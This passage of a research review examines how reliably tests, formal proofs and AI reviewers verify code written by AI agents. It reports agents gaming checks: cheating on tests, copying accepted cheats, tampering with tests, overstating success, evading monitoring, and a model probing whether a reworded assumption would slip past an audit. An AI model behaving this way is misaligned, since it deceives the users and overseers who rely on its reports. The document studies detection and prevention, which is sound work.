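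The two audits used different models and runs, but they may disagree more about what counts as a mistake than about the code. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to TestJack's figure. Rajan then counted a patch as wrong only if three model reviews agreed, and calls the result a lower bound. TestJack keeps a new test if the reference passes it, but a reference also contains arbitrary choices that the instructions leave open, and a test can enforce one of them. The true share of passing patches that are wrong probably lies between 0.9% and 43.5%, a range too wide to be of much use.

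Tests can also reject correct code. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) summarises OpenAI's review of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. In at least 59.4% of them, the tests rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark may be much lower because OpenAI reviewed only tasks that a strong model found hard, but the faulty tasks it found alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Three people had rated each task before it entered the benchmark, partly to catch this fault. OpenAI also judged that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, were broken.

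False rejections distort benchmark scores more as models improve. If the tests for 16% of the tasks rejected every correct solution, an honest and perfect programmer would score 84%. A model could score higher only by guessing what the tests required or by having seen the answers.

Repairing benchmark tasks helps, but it takes a lot of work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that its developers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. A common defect was a test that required names or behaviour the instructions didn't mention. The repairs took engineers 404 hours. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches past the tests for 100 of the remaining tasks, and still succeeded on 23.

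### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

When maintainers decide whether to merge a change into their project, they look at more than the code's output. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to measure whether maintainers would merge a change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for it from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task.

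*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading system in which a change scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker. The other criteria add to the score according to their weight. The grader runs tests on the agent's code, and it also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. If they pass there, they don't detect the problem the agent had to fix. To avoid false rejections, a language model adapts the tests to harmless differences, such as another function name. Other checks cover the size and style of the change.

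In one task, an agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the first line of these warnings will go to the new destination and the rest will still go to the error output. The maintainer had made this a blocker. Another maintainer might have accepted it, and testing the program's current behaviour could not show which of them was right.

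Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces larger tasks and more criteria for thoroughness, which cover what an agent should work out without being told. For example, an agent should fix a bug everywhere it occurs, even if the request mentions only one place. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because reviewers found overlooked cases in the original. This is a problem for audits that treat a merged change as the correct answer.

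| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These scores are from October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The share of changes that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as the score, and probably higher, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points on the other criteria.

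Lu and colleagues report that the first version falsely accepted 81% fewer solutions than SWE-bench Pro. Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check this figure.

### How often models cheat on purpose

The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment look like genuine attempts to solve the problem. A model can also try to satisfy the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Its frequency varies greatly between models.

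*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. The rate was 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the tracker's rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

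The scenarios cover more than test suites. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also counts an agent as cheating if it crosses a boundary it should have respected. Researchers picked the 25 scenarios rather than sampling them from daily programming work, so a rate of 0.8% doesn't mean that a user will meet one case in every 125 tasks.

How often agents cheat on tests depends heavily on their instructions and on what they see happen to other agents' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. On a new problem, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted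 cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Rejecting the cheat offered little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. A checker that catches a cheat should therefore also hide it from other agents.

There is less evidence about real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to look for misconduct in programming sessions from a public collection, and found severe overstatement of success in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion of monitoring or review in 1.9%. These rates suggest that serious misconduct is uncommon in ordinary use, although neither behavior is the same as cheating on a test.

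MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by both Zhang and Rajan, found that models that learned to cheat in coding environments used for real training also became misaligned more broadly. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study with a similar result. Zhang's mild result does not contradict these findings, because the mistakes rewarded in that experiment did not involve cheating. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about a few rewarded cheats than about the same number of rewarded bugs.

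### Ways to make a pass mean more

In Zhang's experiment, adding more tests removed the inflated reward but barely improved the model, so better tests may be more valuable for measuring models than for training them. Even careful test suites have gaps. *CodeAssay* (2026) describes a benchmark of 185 tasks in which a second researcher audited every test suite. A program put 4,008 small faults into the correct solutions to measure what the suites would miss, and the tests caught 82.6% of them. Some of the faults they missed may have been harmless.

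If the tests caught real bugs as often as they caught these faults, and never rejected a correct program, a model that gets 30% of its programs wrong would still have errors in about 7% of the programs that pass. For a model that gets 5% wrong, the figure would be about 0.9%.

Another remedy is to keep some tests hidden, so that a model can't write code to fit them. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 could see some of the tests while it solved short Python problems. The hidden tests then rejected 110 programs that had passed the visible ones, and accepted 910. Hiding the tests also makes attacks harder. Rajan's attacking model succeeded on only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in a related science benchmark, and each time it had read the tests first. But if nobody sees the tests, nobody can object that they require something the instructions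 never mentioned, a fault that causes many false rejections.

An agent can also search for a counterexample, such as the list 7, 7, 4 for `second_largest`. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) tried this on programs that people had submitted for 106 problems on the programming contest site AtCoder. The agents' tests exposed 589 faulty programs that the official tests had accepted, about 2.9% of the accepted programs in the sample. They also caught nearly as many of the officially rejected programs as the official tests did. The same number of random inputs did much worse, so the agents seem to have found inputs where mistakes were likely.

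The new tests may be wrong. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), suites written by language models accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions. In one part of the study, 70% of the suites ran properly but expected the wrong outputs. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair weak suites failed on the reference fix.

A simple precaution is to run each new test on a solution known to be correct and discard the test if that solution fails. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, suites that passed this check rejected at most 5% of correct solutions, while unchecked suites rejected 58% to 92%. Benchmarks usually have a known correct solution, but a user who asks an assistant for new code doesn't. The user can still look at a single counterexample and decide what the answer should be, which is much easier than reading the whole program.

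The last option is to have someone read the code. AI reviewers do this well when a much weaker model wrote it. Zhang gave two AI reviewers a mix of correct programs and incorrect programs by small models that had passed the tests. Given one of each, GPT-5.6 would have ranked the correct program higher about 96% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure fell to 62% when the incorrect programs were its own, and a third model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, scored 64% when judging its own.

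The two models did no better when they checked each other's programs, so bias towards their own work doesn't seem to explain this. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to see. This is only weak evidence, because the study covers two models and one benchmark, and most of the mistakes had no correct answer to the same task to compare them with. If the pattern holds more widely, AI review will be least reliable for code written by the most capable models, which is also the code that people find hardest to check.

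AI reviewers also make mistakes about tests. In Rajan's study, a model judged whether a new test would block a particular wrong patch. Running the test settled 61 of the model's positive verdicts and showed that 30 were wrong. Rajan advises running the code wherever that can decide the question and using a model's judgement only for the rest.

Human review is arguably the best final standard, but it is slow and quite fallible. The people who screened SWE-bench Verified missed flaws, and Cognition's reviewers found overlooked cases in changes that maintainers had already merged.

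### Two experiments still to run

The most important unknown is whether weak tests harm large models during training. Somebody with enough computing power could repeat Zhang's comparison using a frontier model and tasks that take hours instead of minutes. One copy of the model would train on a benchmark's original tests and the other on repaired ones, with the same tasks, seeds and amount of computation. Maintainers and tests would then judge both copies' work on new tasks, and the researchers would measure how often each copy cheats on unrelated work. If training on the original tests lowered the score by less than 1.5 points and the cheating rates were equal, developers could treat weak tests mainly as a measurement problem. If the drop were clearly larger, or that copy cheated clearly more often, they should audit every test suite before using it as a reward.

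The second unknown is how often code that passes its tests is wrong in ordinary use. Researchers could draw a random sample of passing changes by current agents, have independent programmers look for counterexamples, and follow the code for some months to see which bugs appear. With 1,000 changes and a true rate of 7%, close to the rate Rajan found in training data, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points. The programmers would have to agree beforehand on what each request required. Otherwise the estimate would be open to the same dispute as Rajan's 0.9% and TestJack's 43.5%.

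## Whether the method extends to claims that no tool can settle

Running more tests can't settle a disagreement about what a request required. No tool can determine whether a library is well maintained or whether a design will be easy to change next year. Some researchers think people can make more claims checkable, and hope that a model trained on checkable claims will become more careful about the rest. Others argue that tools will never be able to check what matters most about software, such as what the user wanted and whether the design is sound.

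### The case for building on checkable work

The AI researcher Jason Wei set out the first view in July 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, observed that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but checking a finished one takes moments. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five conditions make a task suitable:

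- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that meets all five of his conditions. The claim that a package exists meets the first four. The claim that a package is well maintained fails the first, because people disagree about what counts as good maintenance. People might all agree on whether a library suits a user's PDFs, but finding out takes hours and requires the user's own files.

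Wei also argues that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Reading code for correctness is tedious, but once good tests exist, each new solution takes little effort to check. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it quicker to check whether someone is a Dutch footballer, but many cases will still need research.

*Veritas* (2026) applies this idea to agents that do tasks such as changing bookings. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, so the system has a coding agent write a checker that looks in the database. The checker must fail any attempt that only claims success or does nothing. A database can't show everything an agent did or said along the way, so to check the rest, the coding agent consults a library of 19,603 rules and uses only the ones that fit the task.

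*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts from model outputs that already have labels, such as right or wrong, and searches for a small set of Python checks that together reproduce those labels. Giving a model these checks as a tool raised its accuracy by up to 17.0 percentage points. Somebody has to provide the labels first, so the method makes an existing judgement easier to repeat but can't replace it.

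Tools also can't settle whether a package is well maintained. A team could define "well maintained" as having a release in the past year and a reply to most bug reports within a month, and a script could check both. But a small, finished library that needs no new releases would fail the check, while a neglected one with automatic replies could pass. The team would still be relying on its own opinion, but would state it once instead of for every package.

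### The case that the important claims stay out of reach

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They have started testing agents on long, messy tasks, including AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

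This fits Wei's prediction of a "jagged edge", where AI is much better at checkable tasks. Both sides therefore agree that there is a gap but disagree about how far advance preparation can close it. The rejected papers show that experts can judge open-ended work, but not whether a less demanding check could replace the experts, so they don't settle the dispute. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites evidence of a "reliability cliff", in which agreement with the truth drops sharply once a reward can no longer be checked mechanically.

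Alibaba's Qwen Team makes a more general argument in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Any checker is only a stand-in for what people want, and people often can't say what they want until an example shows them what they left out. Training makes this worse, because the model learns to exploit the difference between the checker and the intention. The Qwen Team compares the usual checkers on three qualities and finds that each falls short on at least one:

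| Checker | Cheap enough for training | Reflects what the user wants | Hard to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only a small part | Fairly |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The Qwen Team concludes that developers have to keep rebuilding their checkers as models improve, and its experiments give some evidence that checking can work. Its coding agents sometimes passed tests by finding the published fix or tampering with the tests. The team added a model that screened out badly specified tasks and a monitor that examined each agent's steps. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents solved by such tricks fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Tests of the finished code can't show whether an agent came by its patch honestly, but a record of its steps made this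 largely checkable. If the same kind of monitor was used to count the tricks, the 0.56% leaves out any it can't detect.

### What a formal proof guarantees

Formal proof checks code more thoroughly than any other method, because a proof covers every possible input instead of a sample. A specification states in a formal language what the program must do, and a tool called a verifier accepts the program only if it can prove that the program meets the specification.

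This sorting routine is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The line beginning with `ensures` is a postcondition, which must be true when the routine finishes.

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no number in the output `b` is larger than a number after it. Whoever wrote it forgot to require that `b` contains the same numbers as the input `a`. The program is useless because it returns an empty list for every input, but the verifier accepts it with a valid proof, since an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

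The obvious repairs also leave gaps. The table shows which outputs each version of the specification allows for the input 3, 1, 3.

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same length, no values added or lost | In order, each value as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 0, 0, 0 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
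| 1, 1, 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 1, 3, 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the last version describes sorting. In Dafny it takes one more line, `ensures multiset(a) == multiset(b)`. The specification still doesn't limit the program's running time. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes models that proved a simpler algorithm than the one requested. For example, they wrote union-find, a method for tracking which items belong to the same group, without path compression, the step that makes it fast.

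A verifier like Dafny's checks a program by turning its specification into proof obligations, which are separate statements that a solver tries to prove. Loops usually need a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. If the invariant is missing or too weak, the verifier rejects a correct program, so false rejections are common. The verifier accepts a program that violates its written specification only if the verifier has a bug or somebody has told it to assume something without proof.

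### Training a model with a verifier

A model that learns from a verifier's verdicts can cheat by weakening the specification or assuming what it should prove. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a reward to prevent this. Their model receives a specification and writes the program and the proof. It has 20 turns in which it can run the verifier, read the errors, run the code and submit its work.

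Most early attempts fail, and a pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish a nearly complete proof from a program that doesn't compile. Ma and colleagues instead give partial credit of

Ω = (sum of *w* × *r*) / (sum of *w*),

where each term covers one kind of obligation, *r* is the share of that kind that the model has proved, and *w* is its weight. When the model has to write the code, postconditions have a weight of 1, and safety conditions, such as staying inside an array, have a weight of 0.5. A program that proves two of three postconditions and both of two safety conditions gets (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.78. The list of obligations comes from the task and not from the model's program, so the model can't earn credit by adding easy ones.

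An audit then adjusts the score. It extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares each clause with the original. Reformatting is allowed, but a program that weakens or drops a clause fails. A second check searches for instructions that make the verifier accept something without proof.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
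| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on two benchmarks. DafnyBench contains mostly short programs that people wrote in Dafny. *SWE-Proof* (2026) pairs each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with a small Python program that models the behaviour a fix must produce. On DafnyBench tasks not used in training, the share with a complete, honest proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. On new SWE-Proof tasks, it rose from 56.3% to 100%. Training with a pass-or-fail reward, under otherwise identical settings, produced a share of only 71.0% on DafnyBench. Ma and colleagues report the training checkpoint that did best on the test tasks, which inflates the figures somewhat, and the 100% result covers 109 tasks.

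The audit caught attempts to cheat. In one case the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model inferred this and inserted an assumption, and the verifier reported that everything was proved. The audit turned the reward into a penalty, and on the next turn the model reasoned about whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit. By the end of training, only 0.4% of its SWE-Proof submissions failed the audit. Ma and colleagues note that the search for forbidden instructions can find only those on its list.

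The audit protects the specification from the model, but it doesn't test whether the specification was any good. If the task had been the faulty sorting routine, the program that returns an empty list would have passed both checks and received the full bonus.

A model can prove a small program correct and still fail to fix the program people run. In a further experiment, the model also had to fix the actual project, and the project's tests checked the fix. Before this training, the model completed the proof for 76.1% of the issues but fixed only 59.6%, so at least 16.5% of the issues had a completed proof but a failed patch. Training raised the share of fixed issues to 72.5%.

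### Who writes the specification

Ma and colleagues' model always received a finished specification. Most users of coding assistants have only a request in ordinary language, so someone has to write the formal version, and models are much worse at this than at writing code. *VeriScale* (2026) made the tests in a benchmark of verified programming harder. For every model in the study, including GPT-5.5, scores for writing code fell moderately and scores for writing specifications collapsed.

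Results on real projects are no better. *SWE-Proof* found that about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed, a figure within the wide range of earlier estimates. Asking for a structured specification in ordinary language did not solve the problem. In an audit, 92% of the specifications from tasks the agent failed to resolve were found to be faulty, as were 51% of those from tasks it resolved.

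A bad specification can also be hard to notice. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examined a system that writes Dafny programs from ordinary requests. Its developers added a check that each postcondition refers to something defined in the task's formal specification. The check flagged 5.3% of programs on the simple HumanEval problems and 10.61% on a harder set. It can only give a warning, because a useful postcondition can fail it and an empty one can pass by mentioning the right name.

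Proofs can let people read the specification instead of the code, but this helps less when the specification is nearly as long as the program. Two lines are enough to specify the sorting routine, whereas in SWE-Proof the median specification has 117 lines and the median complete program, including its specification, has 135. An easier approach is to test the specification against wrong answers. Anyone can see that a sorting specification should forbid an empty output for 3, 1, 3, and a tool can check whether it does.

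Proof therefore extends checking a long way for properties that people can write down exactly. A security team can ask for a proof that a program never reads outside an array, but not for a proof against an attack that nobody has thought of. The verifier checks the program only against the specification, and can't determine whether the specification matches what the user wants.

### Models as reviewers of code

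When no tool can decide a question, developers often ask another model. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding model that OpenAI trained to review code changes. The model can read the whole project and run code. With that access, it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms than a model that saw only the change.

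Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some problems in order to avoid false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. By their reasoning, a comment is worth making when

*PS* − *V* − (1 − *P*)*F* > 0, or equivalently *P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

*P* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is the time a right comment saves, *V* is the time it takes to check the comment, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if it is at least 27% likely to be right. A style comment that would save 3 minutes is never worth making, because the threshold is above 100%. A reviewer used for training should instead catch as many mistakes as possible, because nobody has to read its false alarms.

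In 2025, the OpenAI reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that the company's coding agent had written by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% for changes written by people. An edit doesn't prove that a comment was right, and these figures don't include problems the reviewer missed.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on problems that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. It found many of them again with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. They explain that writing a correct change can take a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only a few targeted checks. But with less computation, the reviewer's success fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. The test also can't count problems that neither version found.

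### When judging is no easier than writing

Trębacz and colleagues' explanation applies to rejecting code, since a reviewer needs only one fault to reject a change, but approving it amounts to a claim about every input. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same problems, including programming problems. The comparison understates how poorly they judged, because guessing helps more with judging than with solving. If half the solutions are right, random guesses about them will be right 50% of the time, whereas random text almost never forms a working program.

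*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) also found a difference between finding a fault and confirming that there is none. The study asked 14 models whether C programs had a certain property, such as never causing a particular kind of error, and the models were better at confirming the property than at detecting violations. Qwen3-32B wrongly approved more programs as they got longer. It caught 90.0% of the violations in programs of up to 25 lines but 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines, while its accuracy on programs without violations stayed about the same. Size made little difference among the Mistral models, which caught 41% to 51% of violations whether they had 8 billion parameters or 675 billion.

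Longer programs also make it harder for tests to stand in for a reviewer. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between the visible and hidden scores grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler. The study measured tests, not reviewers, but its results show that people most need a good reviewer on long programs, where the Qwen model was weakest.

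*Variation in Verification* found that strong models' mistakes are also harder to detect than weak models' mistakes. This fits Zhang's finding that AI reviewers did much worse on programs by stronger models.

Model reviewers do best on questions that people also find easy. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises a Google study in which a model judged 115 bug fixes against a written list of criteria. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The model scored 0.75 on the 70.4% of fixes where the human raters were unanimous, and 0.57 on the rest. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found a model judge highly effective at spotting reward hacking in unambiguous cases, where hidden tests added little.

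Deliberate deception is much harder to catch. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites a study in which a model judge averaged only 55.4% accuracy on security patches designed to mislead it. It also cites evidence that reviewers that run code and reviewers that only read it notice different problems and work best together. A model reviewer is therefore a useful extra check on design and intent. But its approval of a long program from a strong model is weak evidence, and it is even weaker if the author may be trying to hide something.

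The Qwen Team found a similar difference between two judgements about training tasks. Measured against human labels, its model judge scored up to 94.67 out of 100 when judging whether a task's instructions were clear, but at most 81.19 when judging whether the tests matched the instructions. The second judgement is harder because the judge has to work out both what the user wanted and what the tests check.

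### Whether careful habits carry over

If people can't make every claim checkable, the first view depends more on its other assumption, that a model trained where checkers exist will also be more careful where they don't. The closest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who tested their trained models, without further training, on three sets of verified programs not used in training.

| Test set | What was new | Before | After |
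|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Dafny | The problems | 67.9% | 92.4% |
| HumanEval-Nagini | The problems and their style | 40.7% | 54.4% |
| HumanEval-Verus | The problems, the language and the verifier | 17.2% | 36.6% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the model learned a way of working with a verifier and not just habits that suit one benchmark. The last row supports this, since the model had never trained on Rust, the language that Verus checks. But every test set came with a verifier that reported the model's mistakes, so the results don't show what the model would do if it had to decide whether its own evidence was good enough.

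Bad habits seem to spread, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found with models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, but good habits may not spread as easily. A model could learn to support its claims in general, or only when something is going to check them. Both rules earn the same reward during training.

A direct test could involve training three copies of one model on the same coding tasks. The first copy would earn a reward only for working code. The second would also gain or lose reward for each claim in its report, depending on whether the log supported it. The third would get the same claim scores shuffled between reports, to show how much of any change comes from the extra training alone. *Countdown-Code* is a useful template for the tasks because its environment records separately whether a model passed the test and whether it really solved the problem.

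All three copies would then do tasks that involve no code. They could change bookings in a system whose database can confirm each claim, summarise long documents that a reader can check, and recommend one of two business plans, where only an expert can judge the reasons. Raters who don't know which copy wrote a reply would mark each claim as supported or unsupported. They would also count the supported claims, because a copy could otherwise do well by saying very little.

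The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 10% of the first copy's claims are unsupported and the researchers want to detect a fall to 8%. They would need about 3,200 claims from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level. Claims in the same reply tend to be right or wrong together, which could double the number needed.

If the second copy improved only on the bookings, it would have learned to be careful only when a checker is present, and developers would need to build more checkers to extend the benefit. If it also gave fewer unsupported reasons for its recommendations, that would be good evidence of a general habit. It could also get worse at the recommendations because it had learned that only checkable claims carry a penalty. In that case, developers should avoid rewarding checkable claims unless people also score a sample of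 the uncheckable ones.
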